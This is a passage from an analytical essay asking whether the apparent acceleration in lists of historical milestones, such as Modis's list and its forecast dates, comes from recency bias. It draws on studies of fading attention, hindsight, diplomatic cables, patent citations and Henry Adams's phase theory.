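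Pollmann and Baayen (2001), in *Computing historical consciousness*, repeated the exercise with ten collections of newspaper text in six languages. They again found that mentions were inversely proportional to distance in time, whatever the language, culture or date of the text. Unlike a single 1/age curve, however, their data had a break at about 50 years, beyond which mentions declined at a distinctly different rate.

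Historians seem to distribute their attention in much the same way. Pollmann's *The process of cognitive distance* compared the periods covered in *Historical Abstracts*, a bibliography of historical research, with the years mentioned in general English text. For the years 1450 to 1990, coverage and mentions both declined with distance into the past, following very similar inverse curves. A compiler will therefore probably not avoid the bias by consulting historians instead of relying on general knowledge.

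Most surprisingly, Pollmann found the same pattern for future years. Newspapers from 1994 mentioned 2000 more often than 2020, and the inverse curve was again the best fit for the years from 1996 to 2030. It explained less of the variation (84 to 88 percent), partly because writers favour round years. Lost records and forgetting can't explain why more distant future years were mentioned less, so distance alone seems to reduce attention. Pollmann suggests that the further away something is, the harder it is to connect to the present.

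### Following one year as it ages

Counting how often sources from a single date mention different years has a serious weakness, because the count depends on how much happened in each year as well as how much attention people still pay to it. A newspaper might mention 1950 more often than 1650 because more happened in 1950. Milestone lists have the same problem.

A better method is to track mentions of a single year over time, because the events of that year stay the same while attention to them changes. *Quantitative Analysis of Culture Using Millions of Digitized Books* (Michel, Shen and colleagues, 2011) did this for every year from 1875 to 1975, using about 5 million books. Mentions of "1951" rose sharply in 1951, stayed high for three years, halved over the next fifteen and then declined more slowly. Mentions of "1880" took 32 years to fall to half their peak, while mentions of "1973"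 took ten.

These half-lives are about the right size for the modified rule *b*/(*a* + *b*), which needed a half-life of 29 years to match Korotayev's date of 2029. The agreement is only rough, because Michel and colleagues did not fit this curve, and the half-life in books was probably closer to ten years than to 29 by the time Modis compiled his list.

Michel and colleagues conclude that "we are forgetting our past faster with each passing year". If so, the strength of recency bias depends on when a list is compiled. But *Characterizing the Google Books corpus* (2015) gives reasons for caution about trends in the collection they used. The collection includes each book only once, so a bestseller counts no more than a book nobody read. It also contains scientific and medical journals, although Michel and colleagues meant to exclude periodicals. Scientific papers cite recent work by year,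 so a growing share of them could make the past appear to fade faster.

News articles show no such change over a shorter period. Au Yeung and Jatowt (2011), in *Studying How the Past is Remembered*, collected 2.4 million articles published between 1990 and 2010 and extracted 630,000 references to the years 1900 to 1989. When they split the articles into four groups by publication date, the curves had much the same shape. They write that the decline resembles an exponential, but report no formal fit. Because they left out references to years after 1989, the data from their later articles don't cover the most recent past, where an exponential and a 1/age curve would be easiest to tell apart.

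Attention to subjects outside history also commonly fades in two phases, fast and then slow. Online attention to songs falls quickly for about six years before the decline slows, while for athletes the fast phase lasts 20 to 30 years. The sum of two exponentials describes these declines better than a single exponential. Over a few decades, such a sum can closely resemble 1/age. But it can't fully explain milestone lists, because any exponential that fits a few decades would leave almost no milestones from 5,000 years ago.

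### Surveys and Wikipedia

Lists of milestones reflect what people call important more than what they happen to mention. In *Social representations of events and people in world history across 12 cultures*, Liu, Goldstein-Hawes and colleagues (2005) asked people in six Asian and six Western samples to name the most important events in world history and the most influential people of the last thousand years. According to Liu (2009), more than two thirds of the answers came from the past 100 years. When the survey was repeated with students in twelve more countries, including China, India, Russia and Brazil, the share was 72 percent for events and 78 percent for people.

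*Analysing Timelines of National Histories across Wikipedia Editions* (Samoilenko, Lemmerich and colleagues, 2017) applied a similar test to Wikipedia. The study collected the articles on the history of 193 countries in 30 European-language editions, plus every article those articles linked to. The resulting 773,121 articles contained about 17 million year numbers between 1000 and 2016. Depending on the edition, 60 to 80 percent of these dates were from 1800 or later.

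Samoilenko and colleagues did not fit a curve, but the table compares their figure for Wikipedia, along with figures from two kinds of survey, with what the 1/age rule implies. The last column gives a range because the result depends on how the rule treats very recent events. The lower end uses *b*/(*a* + *b*) with *b* at 29, and the higher end uses plain 1/age, starting at an age of one year.

| Measure | Observed | With even attention | With 1/age |
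|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia dates since 1800, out of all since 1000 | 60–80% | 21% | 60–78% |
| Important events from the last 300 years, out of the last 1,000 | 60% | 30% | 68–83% |
| Events and people from the last 100 years, out of the last 1,000 | over 67% | 10% | 42–67% |

Wikipedia matches the rule well. The middle row comes from an older survey of students in Europe, the United States and Japan, which Samoilenko and colleagues cite. Its answers favour recent events less than the rule implies, while those in Liu's surveys favour them at least as much as it implies, and more if people felt free to name events over a thousand years old. In the older survey, 60 percent of answers fall in the last 300 years, while in Liu's, more than 60 percent fall in the last 100. The questions may have been worded differently, or the answers counted differently. Neither set of results is enough to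 determine the exact shape of the decline.

The Wikipedia match also rests on a single proportion. The rule would put 10 to 18 percent of the dates before 1500, but Samoilenko and colleagues describe the counts for that period only as very low, without giving a figure. Some of the tilt toward recent dates comes from their subject, because many of today's countries did not exist before 1800. Their method also misses phrases like "the twelfth century". Other errors inflate the early counts, since about a quarter of the supposed eleventh-century dates were really heights, populations and other numbers.

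The 30 language editions had similar timelines and the same recency bias. On a scale where 0 means identical timelines and 1 means no overlap, the typical difference between two languages' accounts of a country was between 0.06 and 0.16. So it may matter little that, as Korotayev observed, Modis and Panov worked in different languages.

The bias can also pass from one reference work to another. *Filling in the Blanks* (2025), a review of what is missing from the open database Wikidata, found only one study of recency bias there. That study suggested that the bias came from users' interests, Wikipedia, or both. It also noted that other databases built from Wikipedia were even more skewed towards people born recently.

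### Great creators and an almanac

In the 1960s, the anthropologist Charles Gray graded Western philosophers, writers and artists by importance, using the judgements of historians and classical scholars. He added up the grades for fifteen periods between 850 and 1935 and concluded that creativity rose and fell in cycles.

*Growth of Western Civilization* (Taagepera and Colby, 1979) showed that Gray's cycles came from the way he had divided up the past. His periods ranged from 20 to 200 years, and he did not adjust for their length. For example, points per year rose from 35 in 1620–1715 to 37 in 1715–1765, but the total fell from 3,310 to 1,847 because the later period was only about half as long. Modis's widening time buckets carry a similar risk.

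After dividing by length, Taagepera and Colby found accelerating growth instead of cycles. They fitted an exponential, *C* = 0.7*e*^(0.006(*t* − 1000)), where *C* is points per year and *t* is the date. On this curve, creativity doubles about every 116 years.

They then asked whether the growth was real or came from fading memory. The table compares their data with the 1/age rule. Its last column shows what a reader in 1966, when Gray published, would have seen if creativity had been constant and attention had fallen as 1/age. The column is scaled to match the observed figure for 1500–1620.

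| Period | Points per year | Exponential fit | Constant creativity with 1/age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 850–1000 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 12 |
| 1150–1350 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 18 |
| 1400–1500 | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| 1500–1620 | 32 | 20 | 32 |
| 1620–1715 | 35 | 38 | 44 |
| 1715–1765 | 37 | 59 | 57 |
| 1790–1815 | 79 | 86 | 79 |
| 1850–1870 | 148 | 122 | 123 |
| 1890–1910 | 215 | 155 | 197 |
| 1910–1935 | 99 | 177 | 299 |

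From 1500 to 1910, the 1/age rule fits about as well as the exponential. Recognised creativity rose nearly sevenfold over those four centuries, which is roughly what fading attention alone would produce. Before 1500 the rule fails badly, predicting about 22 times as many points for 850–1000 as Gray found. It also predicts about three times too many for 1910–1935, perhaps because historians had not yet settled on the great artists of the 1920s.

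Population growth is another possible explanation. Taagepera and Colby divided their fitted curve by the population of Europe and, from 1750, its overseas offshoots. Creativity per million people still rose about twentyfold between 1000 and 1750, but then fell by a third between 1750 and 1900. They thought it highly likely that the apparent growth came largely from people gradually forgetting the past.

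Researchers measured how much space a world history outline in the 1978 *CBS News Almanac* gave to each century. The outline is probably the closest thing to a milestone list in any of these studies, because its editors had to choose a limited number of events from all of recorded history. Going back in time from the present, coverage fell steeply until 1500 and more gently before that, and the sum of two exponentials described the decline.

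The almanac's coverage declines much more slowly going back in time than Gray's index of creators does. On Taagepera and Colby's curves, creativity 1,000 years ago was 1/400 of its present level, whereas the almanac's coverage is that low only for events 6,000 years ago. This counts against their explanation, because if the almanac shows the normal rate of forgetting, forgetting can account for only part of the growth in Gray's index.

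The almanac is more damaging to milestone lists. Its coverage drops to 1/400 going back 6,000 years. If the latest century counts as 50 years old on average, coverage falls roughly in proportion to 1/age^1.25, slightly faster than 1/age. On Korotayev's curve for Modis's list, the rate of milestones falls by a factor of only 60 to 120 over the same period, depending on the starting year. A compiler who favoured recent centuries as strongly as the almanac's editors did could therefore have produced the whole trend since about 4000 BC even if milestones had occurred at a constant rate.

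However, the editors may have given recent centuries more space partly because more happened in them. Taagepera and Colby note that coverage rose to new highs around 600 BC and AD 1500, when empires were also growing rapidly. Those rises probably reflect events as well as attention. One almanac is also a small sample. Taagepera and Colby asked whether coverage of older events would decline at the same rate in other histories, including one written in 1900.

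### Do the greatest events fade too?

Modis argues that the most important milestones are not forgotten over time. An average decline in attention to past events does not refute this, since it could come entirely from people forgetting minor events.

The news articles partly support him. Au Yeung and Jatowt sorted the references to each past year by topic and compared them with articles published at the time. For China and Japan, the later references differed more from the original coverage for older years. Their explanation is that recent news might mention only one or two events from 1905 but many from 1980. So forgetting is selective, and a few events keep most of the attention a year still receives.

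Founding events seem to be among those that societies keep remembering. Samoilenko and colleagues looked for decades that a country's history mentions more often than other countries' histories do. For China, these included the rise of the Jin (1120s), Yuan (1270s), Ming (1360s) and Qing (1640s) dynasties. Mongolia's history concentrates on its thirteenth-century empire, US history on the Revolutionary War and the Civil War, and Central American histories on the European voyages of discovery and the wars of independence. The method compares countries with each other, not old decades with new ones, so these peaks do not prove that the Ming dynasty gets as much attention as the twentieth century. But a smooth 1/age curve has no such peaks, so age alone is a poor guide to whether a particular event will be remembered. Agriculture and writing are founding events for much of humanity, so the 1/age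 rule may exaggerate how easily a compiler would overlook changes on that scale.

Evidence on famous people points the other way. Michel and colleagues tracked how often books mentioned the 50 most famous people born in each year from 1800 to 1950. For those born early in the nineteenth century, mentions halved about 120 years after their peak, compared with 71 years for those born near the century's end. The results were similar for the 42,358 people in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*'s databases, so expert selection did not prevent the decline. However, choosing 50 people per birth year is much less selective than choosing one milestone per century.

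Gray's grades come closer to testing Modis's reply. If the greatest creators were remembered while lesser ones were forgotten, they would make up a larger share of the creators recorded from older periods. But Taagepera and Colby found that the number of top-rated creators grew by 0.6 percent a year, the same rate as the rest, and that their ratio to the next rank stayed constant from 850 to 1950. This could mean that creativity grew at every level, that the greatest figures were forgotten as fast as the others, or that historians judge people partly against their contemporaries, which would keep the proportions stable.

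### How far back the rule holds

Over the last 500 years or so, attention in newspapers, historical research, Wikipedia and Gray's list of creators is roughly proportional to 1/age. The evidence is weaker for the period between 500 and 1,000 years ago, where attention often seems to fall faster than 1/age. Only the almanac goes back more than 1,000 years, and none of these studies measures attention to events more than about 6,000 years old.

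Attention falls fast enough to account for the shrinking gaps since AD 29, which record loss could not, so part of the bias explanation looks much stronger. But people mention the eleventh century less partly because fewer records of it survive, so measurements of attention already include some record loss. Simply multiplying the two effects together would count that loss twice.

Most of these studies also measure something other than the listing probability. If a newspaper mentions 1950 ten times as often as 1500, it does not follow that its writers consider the transistor ten times as important as the printing press. Popular attention seems to predict the age of the events experts select better than it predicts which events they select. In the second round of Liu's surveys, the Second World War was the most important event and Hitler the most influential person, but Modis's title for the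 entry that includes the war does not mention it.

The 1/age rule is an extrapolation for prehistory. A compiler's attention might keep falling as 1/age for events from 6,000 to 600,000 years old, but newspapers and almanacs rarely mention anything that old, so they cannot show whether it does. If it doesn't, the steady gaps between *Homo sapiens*, burial and rock art in Modis's table would need another explanation, such as record loss or the merging of older events into broader entries.

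## Can an event's importance be judged while it is still recent?

Compilers of milestone lists must rate recent events whose consequences have barely begun, whereas studies of fading attention deal with events whose consequences people mostly know.

### The perfect witness

In the 1960s, the philosopher Arthur Danto argued that even perfect information about the present would not be enough to judge an event's importance. *What did Danto show?*, a paper on his influence, retells his thought experiment about an "Ideal Chronicler" who knows everything that happens at the moment it happens and writes it all down. In 1618, the Chronicler could record that rebels in Prague had thrown royal officials out of a window, but not that the Thirty Years War had begun, because the war's length depended on events still to come. Likewise, the Chronicler would record Isaac Newton's birth as just another birth.

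Danto used the term "narrative sentence" for a description of an event that refers to something later than the event. Most entries on a milestone list are shortened narrative sentences. "The invention of agriculture" describes some people planting seeds by referring to the farms and cities that came afterwards. Even a perfect witness 10,000 years ago would have seen only the planting. A compiler who lists an event from last year also can't see what will come of it, and has far less information than that witness.

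*What did Danto show?* accepts this argument but denies that it is special to history. When a population of animals splits in two, for example, biologists cannot know for many generations whether the split has started a new species. The paper adds that people can also miss the importance of what they see because they lack the concept for it. In 1831, Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours searching a Welsh valley for fossils and missed the scored rocks and moraines a glacier had left around them. Darwin later wrote that the signs were as plain as those of a burnt-down house. Similarly, someone in 1780 could have inspected a steam engine and a cotton mill without having the idea of an industrial revolution.

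The paper concludes that Danto's point has little practical importance, since researchers already know that some explanations can only be given later. Historians can usually wait, but someone who uses milestones to forecast the next few decades can't, because the forecast depends on the most recent ones.

### Two million diplomatic cables

Danto showed that nobody can be certain of an event's importance in advance, but people might still guess well. Risi, Sharma and colleagues tested this in *Predicting history* (2019), using 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department sent or received between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, the department's historians chose 1,723 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, for the official documentary history of American foreign policy.

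The researchers scored 22 pieces of information attached to each cable to estimate how important the cable had seemed when it was written. These included its secrecy classification and a label marking it for the president or the secretary of state. Two historians familiar with the period read hundreds of cables to decide how much weight each piece of information should get.

The scores were informative. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concerned events still considered among the most important of the period, such as the Iranian Revolution and Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia. When the researchers mixed the historians' choices with an equal number of other cables, the scores separated the two groups well. But when all the cables were included, the highest-scoring cables were only four percentage points more likely to be chosen by the historians than the lowest-scoring ones.

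The researchers also trained a machine-learning model to stand in for Danto's Chronicler, using the text of the cables and the historians' choices for 1973 to 1978. The table shows how both methods did on the 321,654 cables from 1979, of which the historians chose 168.

| | Importance when written | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Cables picked as historic | 770 | 200 |
| Picks the historians also chose | 17 (2%) | 27 (14%) |
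| Historians' choices missed | 151 | 141 |

A cable that had seemed important in 1979 was about 42 times as likely as an average one to end up in the official history, yet 98 percent of the 770 cables picked on that basis were left out. The researchers, not the diplomats, made these picks by setting the cut-off between historic and ordinary cables at whatever level gave the best overall result, so the error rate does not show how much diplomats overrated their cables.

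The model may also have done better than the table suggests. Of its 173 wrong picks, 83 were about the same subjects as its correct ones, and the historians may have needed only one or two cables on each subject. If those 83 count as correct, 55 percent of the model's picks were good.

The model's misses are harder to excuse. One cable the historians chose was part of a review of the department's policy against hiring gay people, and the model rated it second lowest of their selections. The cable was unclassified and looked like routine administration, but scholars now see it as part of an important moment in the history of gay rights. The evidence was all available, as it was to Darwin in the valley, but the model had not learned to detect that subject.

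Findings about cables may not apply to milestones, which are very different and can be judged with a thousand years of hindsight rather than a few decades. Modis argues that the greatest events are easier to spot, because people recognised the importance of most milestones instantly, as with the Internet and AI, or in advance, as with nuclear energy. Risi and colleagues agree that people immediately saw some events as historic and still do, including the fall of the Berlin Wall and the moon landing.

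But this argument is based on the share of accepted milestones that were hailed early. A compiler needs to know the share of events hailed today that will become accepted milestones, which can be much smaller. People hailed the moon landing at once and still remember it, but it does not appear in the tables of milestones that Modis published in 2025 and 2026. His two examples of instant recognition, the Internet and AI, are also the newest entries on his list, so there has been the least time to see whether their importance lasts.

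Modis's dating convention also makes recognition nearly always look prompt, because he dates a milestone to when society began to feel its impact significantly, rather than to the original discovery. For example, he puts AI in 2023, although researchers had used the term since the 1950s.

### A score that depends on the next event

The same problem appears inside Modis's method. In his 2002 paper, Modis defined the importance of a milestone as

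importance = added complexity × years until the next milestone.

He reasons that an event matters more if it changes more and if the world it creates lasts longer before the next big change. He has no separate measure of complexity. Because he treats all milestones as equally important, the added complexity is one divided by the gap, which is also the rate of milestones. The Internet, with a gap of 28 years, scores 0.036.

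Modis defended the assumption of equal importance with Pareto's rule, which here means that 20 percent of milestones account for 80 percent of the added complexity. If a compiler keeps only the top events, he argued, their average importance will be large and the differences between them relatively small. But if the rule also holds within the top 20 percent, those events would be very unequal. A fifth of them would account for four fifths of their combined effect, and each event in that fifth would add on average 16 times as much as each of the rest.

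A milestone's score depends on the gap between it and the next milestone, so the newest milestone has no score. The Internet had none in 2002 and received one only when AI was added to the list. The size of that score depended on the date Modis gave to AI. His earlier forecast had put the next milestone in 2033, which would have given the Internet a score of 1/38. Modis notes that AI's arrival ten years early raises the Internet's score. The increase is 36 percent, though nothing about the Internet itself had changed.

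AI has only a forecast score so far. In the 2026 paper, Modis predicts that AI's impact will exceed the Internet's, which in his method means only that he expects the next milestone slightly less than 28 years after AI. His 2025 paper gives two forecasts for AI's score. The one based on 56 major events is 0.0363, just above the Internet's score, and puts the next milestone in 2050. The one based on all 128 events is 0.0350, just below the Internet's, and puts the next milestone in 2052.

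### Forecasts from 2002 to 2026

For 24 years, Modis has published forecasts based on his milestones, so his papers show how his treatment of the most recent ones has changed. The table lists the year each paper gives for the next milestone.

| Year of paper | Newest milestone | Next on S-curve | Next on exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Internet (1995) | 2038 | 2013 |
| 2020 | Internet (1995) | 2033 | 2008 |
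| 2022 | Internet (1995) | 2033 | 2009 |
| 2023 | AI (2023) | 2052 | |
| 2025 | AI (2023) | 2050–2052 | |
| 2026 | AI (2023) | about 2050 | |

In 2002, Modis projected gaps of 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years between the next milestones if the exponential trend continued. Within about 25 years, milestones would be arriving five days apart, and people still alive in 2026 would have seen all the change that would ever happen. He thought this was absurd and used it to argue for an S-curve, which gave gaps of 38, 45 and 69 years.

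The forecasts then moved about five years earlier without any new milestone. The 2002 paper counted the first gap from 2000, while the later papers evidently count it from the Internet milestone in 1995, as the formula requires.

By 2020, three of the dates for which the exponential trend predicted a milestone had passed. Modis wrote that no milestone had appeared in 2008, 2015 or 2018, and took this as confirmation that the idea of a singularity was unnecessary. By 2022, five of the dates had passed, and Modis reported many small milestones in the previous 25 years but nothing like the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy.

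Deciding that nothing important has happened is also an early judgement. Someone who believed in the exponential trend could have proposed the smartphone (2007) for the first missed date and the deep learning breakthroughs of the 2010s for the next two. Modis's list now partly supports this objection, because its entry for 2023 includes big data and social media, which both developed during the years he had described as empty. He had earlier used Facebook as an example of something people overrate because it is recent.

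The absence of a new milestone was also weaker evidence than he thought. In 2022, the Internet was 27 years old, and the shortest gap between milestones on the list he was using was 45 years. A wait of 27 years counts against an exponential that predicted 13, but only a wait lasting past 2040 could show that milestones had begun to slow down.

Modis (2023) had added AI to the list of milestones by November of that year, in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity*. This made the gap after the Internet 28 years, ten fewer than the S-curve had predicted and about 15 more than the exponential had. The S-curve's prediction was closer, but not by enough to decide between the two. In 2025, Modis called his new results largely compatible with the old ones.

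The estimated peak of the S-curve has also moved. In 2002, Modis thought that change had been fastest around 1990. The fits in the 2025 paper put the peak around 2015, roughly three quarters of the way from the Internet to AI. So the estimate moved forward by about 25 years in 23 years. Two estimates are too few to establish a pattern, and Modis also revised his data in between. But one would expect such a shift if the peak depended on when the observer compiled the data.

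### What rule admits an entry?

A compiler can't use Modis's formula to decide whether a recent event belongs on the list, and so needs some other rule. Only events of the highest importance qualify, but an event's importance depends on the length of the gap before the next milestone, which is not yet known for a recent event.

In the 2025 paper, Modis counts an event as a major milestone if it appears at least twice in his sources. These are Sagan's calendar, Boyer's list, a list by Modis and the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz, and a list by ChatGPT that Modis checked and edited. He also wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates in the sciences. After seeing his list, four scientists, two of them laureates, each suggested one or two additions.

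The rule is clear, and a second mention gives some protection against one person's enthusiasm. But it works differently for old and new events. All four lists could mention writing or printing. Sagan and Boyer wrote their lists long before 2023, so only the other two lists and the four advisers could have proposed the AI milestone. One of those two lists came from an AI system, and the advisers had seen the existing entries before adding their own. The mentions were therefore few and not very independent, and all of them came within about two years of the event.

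The time between an event and its listing has also varied. The Internet was about seven years old when it appeared on the list published in 2002, while AI was added before the end of the year that Modis assigns to it. Compilers chose the older entries with centuries of hindsight. A fixed waiting period would treat all events alike, but it would also remove the recent gaps between milestones, which the forecasts rely on most.

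None of this is evidence that AI is unimportant. It may turn out to matter more than anything else on the list, in which case treating all the milestones as equally important would understate AI's importance. But the same list would look just as reasonable today if AI's long-run effects were going to be modest.

### Young patents and young species

Early judgement can also underrate recent events. Economists often measure a patent's importance by how many later patents cite it. Suppose two equally important patents each receive two citations a year. By 2026, one from 2000 will have 52 citations and one from 2020 will have 12. A ranking by total citations would place the recent patent lower only because it has had less time to be cited.

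Researchers can compare patents of the same age, but this only partly corrects for recency, because the standards for granting patents change and the number of citations that new patents make has grown. An older patent might have more citations because of its age, the year it was granted or the years in which others cited it. Any two of these determine the third, so the data cannot fully separate their effects. Milestone lists have a similar problem, because an event's age is the time between its date and the date the list was compiled.

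Family trees of living species show a bias in the other direction. *Inferring speciation and extinction processes from extant species data* (2011) describes a result that the biologist Sean Nee and colleagues published in the 1990s. Lineages with living members seem to build up slowly through most of the past, at the rate new species form minus the rate species die out. Close to the present, they build up at the full rate new species form, because the youngest lineages have had little time to die out. Biologists call this apparent speed-up the pull of the present.

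*History is written by the victors* (Budd and Mann, 2018) gives an example of a very large upturn. Each species has a 0.5107 chance per million years of producing a new one and a 0.5 chance of dying out. The older part of the tree grows by about 1 percent per million years. At the present, the tree's growth rate is 0.5107, about 48 times as high, although the chances of producing a new species and of dying out have not changed.

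If species form and die out at the same rate, Budd and Mann's formula for the chance that a lineage survives reduces to *b*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the lineage's age and *b* is the average lifetime of a species. The same rule makes a steady history seem to converge on a date shortly after the compilation date in milestone lists. With an average lifetime of two million years, half of all new lineages still have living members after two million years, a tenth after 18 million and a hundredth after 198 million.

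Something similar could happen with inventions. Suppose they appear at a steady rate, lead to further inventions and fall out of use at random, and a compiler lists only those whose descendants are still in use. The listed inventions would cluster near the present, even if no records were lost and nothing was forgotten. A compiler in 1980 might have listed supersonic passenger flight, which began in 1976 and ended in 2003. A compiler today would probably leave it out, but might include a current technology that will also fall out of use.

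This is a neat way to get the 1/age rule, but it probably doesn't explain the whole list. It would mean that most inventions as important as writing died out without leaving descendants. That seems unlikely for the last few thousand years, since useful techniques tend to spread and become part of later ones. The effect is more plausible over a few decades, when people are still finding out which inventions will last.

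Real family trees also give reason not to assume that the bias must favour recent events. According to Budd and Mann, trees reconstructed from genetic data typically show no upturn near the present, and many show a slowdown. One leading explanation is that new species take a long time to form, so biologists do not yet count the most recent splits. Another is that environments fill up. Some researchers doubt that the slowdown is real. If the first explanation is right, leaving out the most recent splits hides the excess of young lineages that have not yet died out.

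Milestone lists are exposed to both errors, and nobody has measured which is larger. Early judgement can affect only the recent entries, so it does not explain why the gaps shrink from fire to the Renaissance. Even the printing press is more than five centuries old, which has given compilers ample time to assess it. But early judgement can change the convergence date a great deal. On the curve that Korotayev fitted to Modis's older list, the time from a milestone to the convergence date is about 2.05 times the gap to the next milestone. With AI in 2023 as the next entry after the Internet, the convergence date is about 2052, but it would be about 2020 if the next entry were the smartphone in 2007.

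## Did earlier observers see history converging on their own time?

If recency bias creates the convergence date, people in earlier centuries should have found history converging on their own time. This is hard to check because few people drew up milestone lists before the late twentieth century. The American historian Henry Adams (1838–1918) made the most ambitious early attempt, looking for a mathematical law of acceleration and using it to calculate an end date.

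### Coal and the doubling of force

In *The Education of Henry Adams*, Adams (1918) measured progress by coal. In a chapter he dated 1904, he estimated that the useful power people got from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a 64-fold rise. Better engines accounted for a factor of three or four, and burning more coal for the rest. He compared this with ocean steamers by starting from the 30,000 horsepower of a 1905 ship and halving it every ten years, which gave 234 horsepower for 1835. He thought this was close enough.

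Coal output does not depend on which events a compiler finds important, so recency bias cannot explain its growth. But Adams's figures began in 1840. He assumed ten-year doublings back to 1820 and suggested a doubling time of 50 or 25 years for the eighteenth century, saying that the exact figure "matters little until the acceleration itself is admitted". He then extended a uniform rate back to 1400 and left statisticians to correct it. So he had good evidence of rapid growth in his own lifetime, but could only guess how much slower growth had been before.

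Doubling every ten years does not lead to a convergence date either. It multiplies power by 1,024 each century, and Adams expected every American alive in 2000 to know how to control unlimited power. Half a century later, Allen (1952) used Adams's law to open a chapter of *Faster, Faster* about the changes of his own era.

Two of Adams's remarks fit the charge of recency bias well. He wrote that people in every age had complained of being hurried by nature. He took this as a sign of real acceleration, but people would also complain this way if they all found the changes of their own time the most vivid. He also predicted that the American of 2000 would put the nineteenth century on the same level as the fourth, "equally childlike", which fits how people see less detail in history the further back they look.

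However, he recalled that fifty years earlier scientists had assumed the acceleration could not last. Many people had followed the philosopher John Stuart Mill in expecting a stationary period after the burst of new power. So people could see rapid change in their own time without expecting it to converge on a date.

### The year 1921

Adams calculated his date in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay he finished on 1 January 1909. It appeared posthumously in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (Adams, 1919). The title refers to a chemical rule about changes of phase, such as ice melting into water. Adams treated human thought as a substance that also passes through phases. In his scheme, a Religious Phase lasted from prehistory until about 1600, when Galileo, Bacon and Descartes changed the direction of thought. A Mechanical Phase followed until about 1900, when electricity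 and radium changed it again.

Adams calculated the lengths of the other phases using what he called the law of squares, in which each phase lasts the square root of the number of years in the phase before it. The Mechanical Phase lasted 300 years, so the Electric Phase would last about 17.5 years and end in 1917. An Ethereal Phase would last another four years and bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921".

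Adams also considered extending the Mechanical Phase by a hundred years, which gave an end date of about 2025. The table compares these results with a third version. He thought a physicist might say that the Mechanical Phase had already ended around 1870, when the dynamo came into use, but he did not calculate what would follow.

| | Mechanical Phase ends 1870 | Ends 1900 | Ends 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
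| Religious Phase | 72,900 years | 90,000 years | 160,000 years |
| Mechanical Phase | 270 years | 300 years | 400 years |
| Electric Phase | 16.4 years | 17.3 years | 20 years |
| Ethereal Phase | 4.1 years | 4.2 years | 4.5 years |
| End date | 1890 | 1921 | about 2025 |

Adams called the difference to the last phase negligible. Its length barely changes, but its end date moves by a century. If he had ended the Mechanical Phase in 1870, his calculation would have put the limit of thought 19 years before he finished the essay.

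A more basic problem is that the law's results depend on the unit of time. The Mechanical Phase lasted 300 years, or three centuries. The square root of three is 1.73, so if Adams had counted in centuries, the Electric Phase would have lasted 173 years and the Ethereal Phase 132, ending in 2205. If he had counted in months, the Ethereal Phase would have ended in 1905.

He took only the 300-year length from history and squared it to get the 90,000 years, though he thought few anthropologists would accept less than 100,000 years for the age of human thought. His phases do not shrink to zero, because repeated square roots approach one. If the series went on past the Ethereal Phase, each phase would eventually last about a year, so 1921 is the end of his list of phases and not a convergence date in the usual sense.

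### Was Adams misled by his position in time?

His end date was only 12 years after he wrote, which is roughly what we would expect from a perspective artifact. His division of the past also looks like an extreme case of uneven historical resolution. The Religious Phase covers 90,000 years, with no separate phases for agriculture, cities or writing. He considered putting a boundary around AD 500, when monotheism replaced polytheism, but decided that this change had concentrated religious thought without altering its direction. By contrast, he thought the change around 1900 might come to be seen as the sharpest the human mind had ever made.

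Some of this was a mistaken early judgement. The Ethereal Phase depended on the ether, a substance that physicists thought filled all space and carried light. Adams called it as "undeniable as a granite rock", but physicists soon abandoned it. His emphasis on electricity and the new physics is easier to defend. Modis, writing more than a century later, also gives them a milestone, dated 1903. Panov's list does not include one, so modern compilers disagree about whether Adams overrated the events of his time.

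Adams's series does not match the 1/age rule. Measured back from 1909, the Religious Phase takes up 99.7 percent of the time since it began, and the Mechanical Phase 97 percent, whereas the gaps in Modis's table are mostly around half of each event's age. Adams really did see history reaching its limit shortly after his own time, but he used an arbitrary formula to get there. Like Schmidhuber's imagined historian of 1525, he shows that such forecasts can fail. Coal power had grown rapidly, however, so the failure of his forecast does not show that the acceleration behind it was unreal.

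### What early inventories recorded

Inventories of discoveries offer a better test, because their compilers had less reason to look for a date of convergence. In 1922, American sociologists published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, such as calculus, oxygen and the telephone. They compiled it from histories of science and technology to show that inventions depend on the state of a culture as well as on individual talent.

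The table counts the entries by their earliest date, excluding seven from before 1600 and seven undated ones. The last column shows the counts expected from a steady history if attention in 1922 had faded under the modified 1/age rule, with the 29-year delay that matches Modis's older list. These expected counts are scaled to match the first row.

| Period | Entries on the list | Steady history with fading attention |
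|---|---|---|
| 1600–1649 | 11 | 11 |
| 1650–1699 | 13 | 13 |
| 1700–1749 | 10 | 16 |
| 1750–1799 | 18 | 20 |
| 1800–1849 | 49 | 29 |
| 1850–1899 | 33 | 49 |
| 1900–1921 | 0 | 40 |

The entries peak in the first half of the nineteenth century rather than near 1922, then decline, and none begins after 1899. Discovery is unlikely to have slowed that much, since the years after 1850 brought the dynamo, the telephone and the petrol engine. More probably, the histories did not yet fully cover recent work. Faster communication may also have made it rarer for two people to discover the same thing independently. Either way, compilers do not always favour their own generation. Most of the outside lists that Modis collected also contained few entries from recent centuries.

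A book published the same year, which reprinted the list, does describe a strong acceleration. Its author put about 25,000 years between each of the first three styles of stone tool, 10,000 years between two later ones, and another 5,000 before the Neolithic. He thought change in his own day was fast enough to measure in generations or even decades. He argued that change speeds up because inventions accumulate, and people with more inventions to combine can make more new ones. He also quoted an anthropologist who compared humanity to a 100-year-old man who spent 85 years in kindergarten and ten in primary school, then rushed through the rest of his education.

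This author did consider recency bias. He warned that a yearly list of inventions would make recent years look "unduly large" because their records were fuller. He also thought people might underestimate how much older technology had been lost. He used US patent counts as partial evidence. Officials record patents as they grant them, so later forgetting cannot reduce the count, though a trivial gadget counts as much as the telephone. He expected change to keep accelerating, but gave no end date and cautioned that extrapolation might be inaccurate.

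Edgerton (2008), in *Invention*, points out that historians have studied the invention of only some of the technologies that later succeeded. This bias would affect almost any list of this kind. A compiler close to the event may include promising technologies, such as supersonic passenger flight, that later compilers leave out.

### Franklin in 1800 and a child in 1969

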